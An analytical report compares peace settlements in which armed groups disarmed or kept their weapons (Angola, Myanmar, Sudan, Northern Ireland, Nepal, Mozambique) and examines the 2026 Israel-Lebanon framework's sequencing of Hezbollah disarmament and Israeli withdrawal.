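The Mail & Guardian's *Unita finally disarms* (1998) reported that UNITA had declared its complete demilitarisation on 6 March 1998. The government legalised UNITA as a party and appointed three governors and seven vice-governors from its list. UNITA still held four strongholds in the central highlands, including Savimbi's base at Bailundo, and in June a United Nations report (1998) recorded no progress in getting them back. By August the United Nations had found that UNITA "evidently" kept a significant military capability despite its declarations. The UN force was down to 728 military personnel, only 92 of them observers.

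UNITA repeatedly missed deadlines to hand over its strongholds, and by the government's count its fighters had seized 55 localities since March. *Fierce clashes as Angola unravels* (Gordon, 1998) reported that the UN had confirmed heavy fighting near Huambo in late November. In early December the government bombed Bailundo and launched a ground offensive, and dos Santos called for an end to the peace process. UNITA responded with long-range artillery and mechanised units, which inflicted heavy losses and might have done more damage at Kuito if they had not run out of fuel. UNITA had plainly kept or bought far more weaponry than it had shown the UN.

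UN sanctions monitors later concluded, in a report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum, that Savimbi had used the Lusaka process to rearm heavily and had hidden many fighters for a coming offensive. Human Rights Watch stresses the role of the government, which was weakening UNITA step by step through local attacks, a sponsored breakaway party, and interventions in Zaire and Congo-Brazzaville that cut UNITA's supply routes.

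These two accounts are compatible. After its ally in Zaire fell in 1997, UNITA could expect to grow weaker, and the strongholds were most of what it had left. The government could see that UNITA had a large hidden army and was still buying weapons. Neither side had much reason to believe that the other would stop if its demands were met. The fighting ended only in 2002, after government troops killed Savimbi. A new memorandum then replaced Lusaka's military terms, and UNITA, now defeated, disarmed.

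### Myanmar: one demand, two outcomes

The Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO) signed a ceasefire with Myanmar's military government in February 1994 that did not require it to disarm. According to UCDP's *Myanmar (Burma): Kachin*, the KIO got political autonomy over a special region, where it acted as the local government, and both sides committed to peace and economic development and agreed to open liaison offices. The KIO kept its entire armed wing, which Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Kachin Independence Organisation/ Kachin Independence Army (KIO/KIA)* puts at more than 12,000 fighters in eight brigades. No outside mission monitored the ceasefire. Violence was only sporadic for 16 years.

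The ceasefire did not settle how Kachin State would eventually be governed. The KIO took part in the convention that drafted a new constitution. Crisis Group's *A serious threat to peace in Myanmar* reports that the KIO cooperated more with the government's plans than any other ethnic armed group and got little in return. The 2008 constitution did not reflect its proposals, but required all armed forces in the country to come under the state. The government told the ceasefire groups to turn their troops into Border Guard Forces under the army's command.

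For the KIO, joining the border guard scheme meant surrendering its means of defence after it had failed to get anything in writing about autonomy. It formally refused in September 2010. The Irrawaddy's chronology records that the government then forced the closure of the liaison offices in Kachin State, and that the election commission barred three Kachin parties from the first national election in 20 years. Crisis Group interprets the rejection of a Kachin party as a tactic to push the KIO into the scheme. If so, the tactic was a poor one, because it closed the political route that might have made a smaller army acceptable.

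War began on 9 June 2011, nine months after the refusal, which leaves room for other causes. *Finding an Endgame in Kachin State* (Keenan, 2018) says that the army broke the ceasefire, and emphasises its incursions into KIO territory and Chinese projects there, above all the Myitsone dam. The first clash took place near a Chinese-run hydropower plant, which fits this account. The war continued after the government dropped the border guard demand, so that demand cannot have been the only issue in dispute.

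The demand probably made war more likely in two ways. It showed the KIO that the government no longer accepted a separate Kachin army, even one that was not fighting. The dispute over it also led to the closure of the liaison offices, which were the only means of settling local clashes, so a fight over a few army posts near a dam could spread.

The United Wa State Army received the same demand and also refused it. It emerged from the collapse of Burma's Communist Party in 1989, made a ceasefire with the government that year, and has run its own territory on the Chinese border ever since. Myanmar's army did not attack the Wa, probably partly because of their size. Most estimates give them 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers, well armed by local standards. In August 2009 Myanmar's army instead attacked the much smaller Kokang group next door and overran it in days. Tens of thousands of people fled into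 China, and Beijing complained publicly.

China is the other likely reason. It had close ties with the Wa and did not want a larger war on its border. The Wa also had fewer everyday causes of conflict with the army, which had almost no presence in their compact territory, whereas Kachin and government positions lay close together in many places. All these factors favored the ceasefire, so the Wa case can't show which mattered most. It does show that an armed group can keep its forces despite a demand to absorb them if attacking the group looks dangerous enough.

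### Sudan: two years or ten

President Omar al-Bashir's government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in 2013 from militias that had fought for it in Darfur, not through a peace agreement. A 2017 law recognised them as part of the state's military, but they kept their own commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who answered to Bashir. After the generals removed Bashir in 2019, the army's chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, deleted the article that had placed the RSF under the armed forces' law. Sudan again had two armies, as it did when the south had a separate army until 2011, but this time both were official.

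The RSF recruited its own men, earned money from gold and from service in Yemen, and kept bases in the capital, Khartoum. Burhan governed as chairman, with Hemedti as his deputy, and in October 2021 they overthrew the civilians they had been sharing power with. When protests and a collapsing economy made military rule untenable, both men signed a framework agreement with civilian parties on 5 December 2022. It provided for a civilian-led transition and a single professional army that would include the RSF.

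The framework left the hardest question, how to merge the two forces, to a final agreement due in April 2023. The army wanted to finish integration in about two years, while the RSF asked for ten. Until the forces merged, Burhan wanted the RSF under the army's chief, while Hemedti preferred to have it under a civilian head of state. A UN political mission in Khartoum helped with the talks, but no peacekeepers stood between the two forces.

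Two planned signing dates passed without a signature. Both sides moved troops into the capital, and on 13 April an RSF column took up positions near the air base at Merowe, in the north. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April, and each side says the other fired first.

Many Sudanese describe the war as a power struggle between two generals, with integration as the pretext. Personal ambition is a better explanation for the generals' refusal to yield than for the timing of the war. They had been rivals for years and had still carried out a coup together. The situation changed in early 2023, when either one general was about to lose his army or the other was about to accept a rival army for another decade.

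More than three and a half years later, the war continues. It has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced around 14 million, according to aid organisations cited in The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). By mid-November 2026 the army had retaken more than 30 towns and villages in Kordofan that month and was about 60 km from Al Nuhud, an important RSF-held city. An analyst at the conflict monitor Acled partly linked this progress to a wave of defections among RSF commanders. The RSF still holds El Fasher in Darfur, which it captured in October 2025. Fewer than 70,000 people remain there, according to The Rio Times' *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026). Hemedti heads a rival government that the main international mediators do not recognise, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (2026).

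Diplomacy has stalled on much the same issue as in 2023. In September 2025 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates proposed a three-month truce, followed by a permanent ceasefire and a transition to civilian rule. Burhan rejected the plan, saying it "effectively eliminates the existence of the armed forces". The Rio Times' *UAE Quits US-Led Sudan Peace Group* (2026) reports that the Emirates left the group on 2 December 2026. The army accuses them of arming the RSF, which they deny. In a late November statement carried by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the army vowed to fight on until the country was "cleansed" of the militia.

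### Losing an election and losing an army

UNITA treated its army as a fallback in case it lost Angola's 1992 election, and it returned to war when it lost. RENAMO in Mozambique also had soldiers and territory when it lost the 1994 election, but it stayed at peace. The danger in Angola came from a combination of conditions: the rebel army was nearly intact, the election gave the loser very little, and the winner had just sent most of its own soldiers home. A later election would have helped only if UNITA had used the extra time to disarm, and its record after 1994 makes that doubtful.

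The wars in Myanmar and Sudan followed attempts to absorb a retained force. Angola's 1998 war mostly fits this pattern, since the government attacked when UNITA would not give up its last strongholds. In Powell's terms, absorption threatens a large and rapid shift in power. If the RSF's strength had passed to the army at an even rate, the two-year plan would have shifted five times as much each year as the ten-year plan. The slower plan was safer for Hemedti, but it would also have given him eight more years to recruit, buy arms and perhaps change his mind. The side that wants absorption may therefore prefer to fight early, so a retained force can lead to war even if it does not attack first.

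Greed is a serious rival explanation because UNITA had diamonds, the RSF had gold and the Kachin had jade. Income from these resources explains how a group could afford to keep an army and why it would resist giving up the land that paid for it. It explains less well when the groups returned to war, because they were already earning this income in peacetime, and the Wa did good business for decades without resuming fighting. The exception is where the state began to take the mines, as in Angola in 1997.

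Access to outside arms doesn't predict the outbreaks well either. UNITA returned to war in 1998 after losing its supply route through Zaire, while the Wa, who had the strongest foreign backer of any group here, kept the peace. Foreign supplies probably matter more for how long a war lasts and how destructive it becomes. Enforcing the embargo on UNITA before 1998 might have changed its decision to return to war, but nobody did so.

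The argument that weak mandates led to renewed war is strongest for Bicesse, where 350 unarmed observers could neither guard the weapons nor protect anyone who gave them up. But the Kachin ceasefire had no outside monitors and lasted 13 years longer than Lusaka. Under Lusaka, the UN had troops and some influence, and in September 1995 pressure from the UN and the United States stopped a government offensive in the diamond provinces. The mission also knew about the missing soldiers, the broken rifles and the warehouse at Negage, yet it kept shrinking. A stronger mandate would have helped only if governments had been willing to act on what the mission had already found.

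## When has a settlement survived although a side kept its weapons?

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), Nepal's Maoists, the rebels of southern Sudan and Mozambique's RENAMO all kept weapons or soldiers after a peace agreement. None of the four wars resumed on its old scale. However, new fighting began in Mozambique in 2013, and southern Sudan kept an army that later split into factions that fought each other.

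| Case | What the party kept | Who could reach it | What replaced trust | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1998–2005 | The IRA's arsenal, in hidden dumps | The IRA | Foreign inspectors and an independent commission | The IRA put its weapons beyond use |
| Nepal, 2006–2012 | About 3,400 registered weapons, and an army in camps | Maoist commanders, who had the keys | UN cameras and sirens, and an equal number of locked army weapons | The national army took the weapons and about 1,450 fighters |
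| Sudan, 2005–2011 | A complete southern army | Its own commanders | Control of territory, UN troops and a promised referendum | The south became a separate state |
| Mozambique, 1992–2023 | An armed guard and hidden weapons | RENAMO's leader | UN troops until after the first election, then very little | New fighting, then a second disarmament |

### Northern Ireland: weapons in hidden dumps

The IRA fought for almost 30 years to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a regional government in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, had to share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The IRA was not a party to the agreement. Sinn Féin, the political party tied to the IRA, did join it, but promised only to use whatever influence it had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years.

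The IRA wanted to see whether the peace would last before it disarmed. Its weapons also gave it bargaining power it could not get any other way, according to the researcher Neil Jarman, cited in Upshaw's *How Peace Came to Northern Ireland*. They were much less useful as protection, because the British army still had more than 14,000 soldiers in Northern Ireland in 2003–2004. The IRA could bomb English cities again, as it had after breaking its ceasefire in February 1996, but it didn't need a large arsenal for that. Former members of several paramilitary groups also told Upshaw that weapons were easy to replace. The IRA therefore stood to lose much less military power by disarming than UNITA did in Angola.

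The IRA objected largely to the appearance of surrender. In September 1997 the British and Irish governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. The IICD's *Initial Report* described the commission's main challenge as "not technical but psychological". Nobody the commissioners consulted believed that paramilitary groups would simply hand over their weapons, so the commissioners also offered to collect them from places the groups named, or to watch the groups destroy them. The law banned forensic tests on anything the groups gave up, so a surrendered gun could not help convict its owner.

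Unionists entered a government with Sinn Féin in December 1999, before the IRA had given up any weapons. Peter Mandelson, the British minister for Northern Ireland, suspended that government ten weeks later, in February 2000, after the parties failed to agree on IRA decommissioning (The Irish News, 2017). In May the IRA pledged to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use, and the government returned at the end of the month.

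The IRA also agreed to show some of its dumps to two outsiders, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa. In June, their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) described a substantial amount of weapons and explosives in safe storage. They said they had made sure they would detect any use of these, but did not give their method or the number of dumps. After a third inspection, in May 2001, they again reported no tampering (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001). The inspections could show that the weapons they had seen were still in place, but not whether the IRA had others elsewhere. The unionist leader David Trimble accepted the inspections as a way to build confidence, but told reporters that the dumps were "not the permanent solution", according to The Irish Times.

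Trimble resigned as head of the government in July 2001 over the lack of progress. Erskine May, the guide to British parliamentary procedure, records one-day suspensions of the government on 10 August and 22 September. These were a legal manoeuvre, and the first gave the parties another six weeks to find a solution. The IRA carried out its first act of decommissioning that October and two more in April 2002 and October 2003, according to CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. Between the second and third acts, in October 2002, London suspended the government again over allegations of IRA spying inside it, and this suspension lasted until May 2007.

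Suspension gave unionists a penalty short of war, but a crude one, because it also removed ministers whose parties had no weapons. Its effect on the IRA is also hard to judge. The first decommissioning came a month after the second one-day suspension, but also six weeks after the September 11 attacks, which had made Americans much less tolerant of armed groups.

On 28 July 2005 the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign and ordered its units to dump their arms. In September the commissioners worked long days at the sites, starting at six in the morning. De Chastelain and his Finnish colleague, Tauno Nieminen, handled every weapon, but the law barred them from noting serial numbers. A Methodist minister, Harold Good, and a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, watched. In its report, reproduced in full in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commission concluded that the IRA had decommissioned "the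 totality" of its arsenal.

Three commissioners and two clergymen saw the IRA give up these weapons, but the evidence that it had no others is weaker. De Chastelain explained his reasoning to journalists in CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). The IRA had told him that it was handing over everything, and the quantities were consistent with British and Irish estimates, though these were broad ranges. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many different sizes, which suggested that IRA members had emptied small hiding places around the country. He admitted that he could not know for certain.

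Four months later, security sources told the commission that some IRA members had kept handguns and other arms, apparently without their leaders' approval. The Irish police had no such intelligence, and the commissioners stood by their original finding in the *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (The Irish Times). A few hidden handguns would not have mattered much militarily, but the claim reached a public that already had little reason to trust the process.

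### What the secret inventory cost

The commissioners listed everything they saw. Publishing the list might have persuaded some doubters, but they kept it secret, and the IRA had refused to allow photographs. De Chastelain had pressed the IRA for years to be more open, but he thought there would have been no decommissioning at all without confidentiality. The rival paramilitary groups did not want to appear to be disarming faster than one another, so the commission planned to give its inventories to the two governments only after every group had finished.

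The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning never published the details of the disarmament it oversaw in Northern Ireland. Paterson told the British Parliament in July 2011 that the commissioners had argued in their final report that the details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed (*Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*). Northern Ireland's first minister criticised the omission, according to 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011). The US State Department now holds the records.

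The secrecy gave Ian Paisley many grounds for objection. He led the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), by then the largest unionist party and essential to the next government. After meeting the commissioners, he complained in *Statement by Ian Paisley* (2005) that the clergymen had arrived at the site with the IRA and that neither the commission nor the government had appointed them. He also learned that the commissioners had received a revised list of weapons, but they would not tell him whether the number had gone up or down.

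Early the next year, a newspaper surveyed 100 delegates at the DUP's conference. Only 4 percent believed that decommissioning was complete, and 93 percent did not, according to The Irish Times' *DUP membership divided over power sharing*. These were activists in the most sceptical large party, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thought. But even Reg Empey, who led the more moderate Ulster Unionists and accepted that something significant had happened, regretted that it had "failed to maximise public confidence" (*Statement by Reg Empey*, 2005).

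In May 2007 Paisley nevertheless formed a government with Sinn Féin without the inventory. By then people could see that Sinn Féin had accepted the police, the British army was removing its watchtowers, and the IRA had not resumed its campaign. Secrecy probably contributed to the 20-month delay between the final decommissioning and the new government, but publishing the inventory might have prevented the decommissioning. De Chastelain is the main source for the claim that publication carried this risk, and he was defending his own decision, but the IRA's refusal to allow photographs supports him.

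The IRA kept its organisation after giving up its weapons. No agreement required paramilitary groups to disband, and in October 2015 the police and the security service MI5 reported that the groups' structures still existed but that the groups were unlikely to recover their old strength. The structures had been useful, because commanders who could still give orders had kept many members from joining splinter groups. This is an argument for disarming a group before dissolving it, at least where its leaders want peace.

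### Nepal: two armies under lock

The UN inspected Nepal's weapons much more openly. The Maoists' containers had locks, cameras and sirens, and each storage area had a fence and floodlights that came on automatically after dark. The Maoist commanders kept the keys, but a device on each container door recorded when anyone opened it.

The two armies had representatives on joint teams that monitored the ceasefire, but these teams could not inspect the stored weapons. According to the text in PA-X, UN monitors inspected each side's weapons with a representative of that side. This kept each side from learning exactly where and how the other stored its guns. The UN could visit the Maoist camps without warning but had to notify the commander of an army barracks when it arrived.

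Nepal's army stored its share at Chhauni Barracks. Seventy staff in 14 teams put a barcode on each weapon and placed it in one of 14 containers, under cameras and a round-the-clock UN presence, according to a UN statement carried by RAOnline. The army stored as many weapons as the Maoists did, but this was a smaller sacrifice because the army was several times larger and kept most of its weapons in its other barracks.

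Confinement to those barracks limited the army more than the containers did, though the confinement had many exceptions. The 28 November version of *Nepal Government, Maoist Arms Management Agreement* (2006) let soldiers guard borders, banks, airports and important people, help after disasters, and serve in UN peacekeeping missions. They could also hold limited live-fire exercises with 48 hours' notice. But the army could replace lethal weapons only if the interim government decided it should or both parties agreed. This restriction gave the Maoists some assurance that the army would not use the truce to become much stronger.

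The agreement also gave fighters a reason to stay in the camps. Only those who registered could get assistance or later join the security forces. To qualify, they had to have joined the Maoists before 25 May 2006 and been born no later than 25 May 1988. The UN mission eventually accepted 19,602 people as Maoist fighters. The 3,427 weapons that Nepali Times counted amount to fewer than one for every five of them. Even with the weapons they were accused of hiding, the Maoists could not have armed most of the people in their camps.

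The Maoists' political success matters at least as much to the settlement's survival as the locks on their weapons containers. They won the most seats in the 2008 election, and their leader, Prachanda, became prime minister. He resigned in 2009 after a dispute over his attempt to dismiss the army chief, but his party stayed in parliament and led the government again from 2011. The UN mission left in January 2011, and the containers remained safe without it for the last 15 months.

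About 1,450 fighters, 7 percent of those the UN had accepted as combatants, joined the national army in 2012. Most of the others took cash and went home. The Maoists lost the November 2013 election badly, coming third, and did not return to war, but by then they no longer had an army. Nobody knows whether they would have returned to war, as UNITA did after losing in 1992, if they had lost the 2008 election while their commanders still held the keys to the stored weapons.

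### Sudan, 2005–2011: keeping an army until the vote

Southern Sudan's rebels kept their weapons without locking any of them up. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM) signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement with the government in Khartoum in January 2005. For the six years until the referendum on independence, it ran the south, commanded its own army, and received about half of the revenue from southern oil. It spent much of this money on the army. One purchase became public in 2008, when Somali pirates seized a Ukrainian ship carrying 33 tanks, apparently bound for the south.

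In January 2011 almost 99 percent of southern voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a state in July. The best evidence that the south's own army helped to secure this vote is the 1972 peace agreement, which gave the south autonomy and absorbed many of the Anya-Nya rebels into the national army. In 1983 President Jaafar Nimeiri abolished the autonomy, southern soldiers mutinied, and a second war began. The SPLM came out of that war determined not to rely on the government's promises again.

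The 2005 agreement also promised the people of Abyei, a disputed border area, a vote on whether to join the south. Khartoum and the SPLM could not agree on who was entitled to vote, so the vote did not take place as planned, and northern troops seized the area in May 2011. The south had the same army and the same signed promise there, but it did not control the area. Its army seems to have protected voting only in the territory it held. In South Kordofan, another area north of the new border, fighters allied with the SPLM were at war with Khartoum before the south became independent.

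Khartoum had other reasons to let the south go. It was fighting in Darfur, the United States was offering better relations, and southern oil would still need the pipeline through the north. The UN also had about 10,000 troops in the country. Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis, in *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation*, think that these troops made attacks less likely, and that the SPLM had been strong enough to win early concessions on the referendum. They add that the two sides had carried out about 70 percent of the agreement after seven years. That average is weak evidence of whether the southern army mattered, because the southerners cared most about one item, the referendum. But without that army, Khartoum could have cancelled the vote with little risk, so the army was probably necessary even if it was not enough.

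South Sudan had few institutions at independence, and the army was the strongest of them. Before the independence referendum, the SPLM had brought rival southern militias into the army, including some that Khartoum had armed. This kept the south united until 2011 and denied Khartoum allies there. But many of these units still answered to their old commanders, and the government had to keep paying for their loyalty. In December 2013 the army split between supporters of President Salva Kiir and those of his former deputy, Riek Machar. The war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people.

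The force the southerners kept served its purpose, then became the main danger to them. The 2005 agreement could hardly have prevented this, since it dealt with the balance between north and south and ended when the south left. The south's departure left Sudan with one army fewer, but the government in Khartoum then created the RSF, which became a rival to its own army. The two have been at war since 2023.

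### Mozambique: the guard that never disbanded

Under Mozambique's 1992 peace accord, RENAMO's soldiers were supposed to go home or join the new army, and most did. But the accord let RENAMO protect its own leaders with bodyguards whom the government would treat as police. RENAMO kept these guards and hidden weapons in its old strongholds in central Mozambique long after the UN mission had left. Its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, controlled both, and nobody outside RENAMO counted them.

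For 20 years the guard hardly mattered. RENAMO sat in parliament, and Dhlakama came close to winning the presidency in 1999, with almost 48 percent of the vote. By 2009 his share had fallen to about 16 percent. The governing party, FRELIMO, controlled the state and would control the income from the country's new gas fields. In 2012 Dhlakama moved back to a bush camp in the Gorongosa hills and demanded changes to the election rules and the army.

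Fighting began in April 2013, when police broke up a gathering of RENAMO veterans and RENAMO men attacked a police post the next day. In October government troops captured Dhlakama's camp, and RENAMO declared the 1992 accord over. A truce allowed RENAMO to take part in the 2014 election, in which Dhlakama's vote recovered to about 37 percent. Fighting resumed the following year and lasted until the end of 2016.

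In the terms of the worked example, RENAMO's share of the deal had fallen below what it could expect from fighting. Its armed men could not win a war, but they could stop traffic on the main north–south road, and this brought the government back to negotiations. The government conceded changes to the election rules and later agreed that each provincial governor would come from the party that won the province. The guard had served as insurance by protecting RENAMO's political position, but it had also allowed a party with a shrinking vote to use force to demand what it could no longer win in elections.

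Dhlakama died in 2018, and his successor signed a new peace agreement in August 2019. That October, FRELIMO won every province in an election that RENAMO called fraudulent. RENAMO disarmed anyway, apart from a splinter group that fought on until government forces killed its leader in 2021. The disarmament programme covered 5,221 fighters, far more than a bodyguard would require. Some had presumably rejoined after 2012, and others may have come forward for the benefits. RENAMO closed its last base in June 2023, after the government finally agreed to pay pensions to RENAMO veterans. RENAMO's candidate got less than 7 percent of the vote in the 2024 presidential election, and the party did not go back to war.

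Mozambique's 1992 accord was a success in the sense that the civil war did not return. That war may have killed a million people, and the fighting of 2013–2016 was tiny by comparison. But the accord failed to achieve disarmament for three decades. Villagers in the central provinces suffered as a result, and thousands fled to Malawi. The UN could have pressed Dhlakama to disband the guard while UN troops were still in the country, but he might then have refused to take part in the first election.

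### Conditions the cases share, and those they do not

In each country, the armed party had a political stake that it could lose by fighting. Sinn Féin had seats in government, the Maoists won an election, the SPLM ruled the south and had a date for its referendum, and RENAMO won a large share of the vote until the 2000s. UNITA had few political prospects after losing the 1992 election. But it was offered ministries and governorships in 1994 and still returned to war, so a political stake is not enough to prevent war.

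The other side's patience may explain more. Northern Ireland and Nepal both missed their disarmament deadlines by years, and neither government sent troops to take the weapons. Angola's government tried to take UNITA's strongholds by force in 1998, as Mozambique's did with RENAMO's camp in 2013. It is easier to be patient with a party that is not getting stronger. Inspections of the IRA's arms dumps and an inventory of the Maoists' guns offered some reassurance about this, but nothing similar restrained the SPLM, which bought tanks while Khartoum also rearmed. Khartoum may have been patient more because an attack on the south would have brought heavy losses.

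The cases have much less in common in how they were monitored. A handful of foreigners monitored the IRA, while the UN had unarmed monitors in Nepal and thousands of troops in Sudan. Nobody monitored RENAMO's guard for most of its existence. Ross argues that unarmed monitors are effective when the parties have reached a political settlement and are committed to carrying it out. This fits Nepal and Northern Ireland, but it makes the monitors' contribution hard to measure, because committed parties might have kept the peace without them.

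Most fighters in Northern Ireland, Nepal and Mozambique eventually left armed life because they were older, had a party to vote for, or received money. Merging the armies played a smaller part, since no IRA unit joined the British army, few Maoists joined Nepal's, and RENAMO kept its guard alongside Mozambique's merged army for almost 30 years. South Sudan's soldiers had few such ways to leave armed life. Their leaders kept the largest force of the four and had the least reason to dissolve it, because it was now a state's army.

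## Who should move first when disarmament is traded for withdrawal?

Israel says it will leave southern Lebanon once Hezbollah has disarmed. Hezbollah wants Israel to leave first, after which it would discuss its weapons with other Lebanese parties. The dispute is about *sequencing*, the order in which the sides carry out their obligations, and it is hard to settle because whoever goes first gives up bargaining power. Once Israel has withdrawn, it can no longer offer its departure in exchange for Hezbollah's rockets, and Hezbollah would have little left with which to press Israel to leave if it destroyed them first.

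Israel's withdrawal would probably be easier to reverse than Hezbollah's disarmament. Israel took its current strip of southern Lebanon in the war that began in March 2026 and could probably take it again, whereas Hezbollah needed decades and Iran's help to build its arsenal. On that measure, Israel risks less by going first. But a withdrawal is easy to verify, while rockets can stay hidden in cellars for years, so Israel would have to take Hezbollah's disarmament on trust. If it misjudged, its northern towns would come under fire before its army could return.

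Small reciprocal steps are meant to avoid this problem, and recent plans for both Lebanon and Gaza rely on them. By December 2026, neither plan had made much progress.

### Lebanon before the 2026 framework

Hezbollah escaped the disarmament of Lebanon's militias after 1989 by calling itself a resistance movement against Israeli occupation. In May 2000, Israel ended its 18-year occupation of the south, and the UN confirmed the withdrawal. Hezbollah kept its weapons, saying that the withdrawal was incomplete because Israel still held the Shebaa Farms, a small area that the UN treats as Syrian.

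Security Council Resolution 1559 of 2004 then called for all militias in Lebanon to disarm and all foreign forces to leave. Syria's army left in 2005, but Hezbollah did not disarm. Resolution 1701 ended a war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006 and barred armed groups from the area between the border and the Litani river, about 30 km to the north. Israel pulled out almost completely within two months. Hezbollah then built a much larger arsenal, some of it south of the river.

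Hezbollah began firing at Israel again on 8 October 2023, in support of Hamas. A ceasefire followed in November 2024, after Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders and invaded the south. Kataeb's *Full Text of Lebanon-Israel Ceasefire Agreement*, which reproduces the text Lebanon's prime minister gave to his cabinet, describes the deal as a step towards carrying out resolution 1701. Israel was to withdraw within 60 days while Lebanon's army moved in and dismantled unauthorised military sites, starting south of the Litani. Israel kept five hilltop positions after the deadline and went on bombing what it called Hezbollah targets. Hezbollah maintained that the ceasefire required nothing of it north of the river.

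| Agreement | What armed groups must give up | What Israel must do | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1701, 2006 | Any armed presence south of the Litani | Withdraw from Lebanon | In parallel |
| Lebanon ceasefire, 2024 | Military sites, starting south of the Litani | Withdraw within 60 days | In parallel |
| Resolution 2803 on Gaza, 2025 | All weapons, permanently | Withdraw, except from a perimeter | Withdrawal tied to disarmament milestones |
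| Lebanon framework, 2026 | All weapons, everywhere in Lebanon | Withdraw in phases | Verified disarmament first |

The newer texts call for the armed group to do much more of its disarming before the other side withdraws. Israel had concluded from its experience in 2006 that when withdrawal and disarmament were supposed to happen in parallel, only the withdrawal took place.

In August 2025 Lebanon's cabinet took up the demand itself, adopting a policy that only the state may hold weapons and telling the army to begin carrying it out in the south. According to *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, the army announced in January 2026 that it had substantially finished the first phase, although it could not reach some places. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on 2 March Hezbollah fired at Israel in Iran's support. Long War Journal's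 *The Israel-Lebanon framework agreement explained* (2026) notes that Hezbollah then fought from the area the army had said it controlled.

The Lebanese government banned Hezbollah's military activities on the day the group opened fire. Israel bombed Lebanon as far north as Beirut and occupied a strip about 10 km deep along the border. Three ceasefire arrangements followed between April and June. The June version depended on Hezbollah ceasing fire and leaving the area south of the Litani, according to Naharnet's *The 'pilot zones' and the plan for a Lebanon ceasefire* (2026). Hezbollah rejected it and demanded a comprehensive ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal.

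### What the framework of June 2026 requires

Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a 14-point framework in Washington on 26 June 2026. Hezbollah took no part in the talks, and its leader, Naim Qassem, called the agreement "null and void". Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026) describes the deal as a return to the "land for peace" formula that Israel used with Egypt in the 1970s. Egypt's president commanded the army that had to keep that peace, but the Lebanese government has to obtain peace from Hezbollah, which it does not command.

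*Trilateral Framework Between the United States of America, the State of Israel* (JNS, 2026) calls for a "reciprocal, sequenced process". Lebanon's army is to restore the state's authority, "pending the verified disarmament" of armed groups, which will let Israel's forces leave progressively. The process starts in pilot zones, small areas where the army takes over security. A confidential security annex explains how. A journalist published the annex three days after the signing (LBCI, *Hiba Nasr shares security annex to framework agreement between Lebanon and Israel*, 2026), and L'Orient Today's *The Lebanon-Israel 'Security' annex agreement revealed* (2026) confirmed it was authentic.

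Under the annex, each zone goes through four steps:

1. Clearance: the authorities take legal measures against armed personnel and destroy or disable weapons, tunnels and command centres.
2. Verification: a third party that both governments accept confirms that the zone is clear.
3. Army control: "highly-qualified" Lebanese troops take sole charge and keep armed groups from coming back.
4. Reconstruction: the Lebanese state rebuilds, with foreign help.

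The four steps do not include Israeli withdrawal. Under a separate clause, Israel will reduce its forces in phases as the Lebanese army deploys, but only "pending successful completion" of a disarmament process that the parties had not yet agreed on. Neither document contains a date.

The framework can be read in two ways. If success in one zone earns withdrawal from that zone, Lebanon can trade village by village, in small steps. But the framework also says that disarmament "in all of Lebanon" will remove Israel's need to be there, which suggests that Israel may stay until disarmament is complete. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, took the second reading within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the fraught Israel-Lebanon accord that critics say was built to fail* quotes him as saying that Israel would not "withdraw a millimeter" before Hezbollah had disarmed. Lebanon's president,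 Joseph Aoun, presented the deal as a way for displaced people to go home under a state with no rival on its territory.

The order is also awkward in practice because Lebanese troops cannot easily clear a village that Israeli troops occupy. Israel has to either leave before the clearance that is supposed to justify its withdrawal or do the clearing itself. Long War Journal prefers the second option. It argues that small pilot zones could work if Israel removed Hezbollah's weapons and the Lebanese army then kept the group out, since this would spare the army a fight it has always avoided. But this would also mean more Israeli operations in Lebanese villages, which Lebanon's government is trying to stop.

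### The pilot zones in practice

The first pilot area, launched on 20 July, consisted of the villages of Froun, Srifa and Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh. Israel could begin there easily because little or no immediate withdrawal was needed, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *Lebanon pilot begins, but Hezbollah tensions leave key questions unresolved*.

Israeli troops did pull back from Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, after weeks of negotiation over the handover. *First test of US-backed 'pilot zones' in south Lebanon lays bare difficulties*, a Reuters report in The New Arab, describes how, within hours, Israeli units a few hundred metres away accused the arriving Lebanese soldiers of coming too close and fired warning shots. The Lebanese soldiers spent two days clearing rubble and helping paramedics recover the bodies of Hezbollah fighters. Residents returned in convoys on 24 July to a village half in ruins. The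 mayor said 70 or 80 villages were still occupied.

Lebanon proposed to speed up the process by dividing the occupied strip into two or three large zones. At talks in Rome in early August, it asked for the towns of Khiam and Bint Jbeil, then suggested Zawtar al-Sharqiya after Israel refused both, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon-Israel Talks Yield No Results*. The talks ended without agreement on that either. CSIS's *Beyond the Rome Talks* reported that Israel had insisted before the talks that it would not discuss further withdrawal from its buffer zone.

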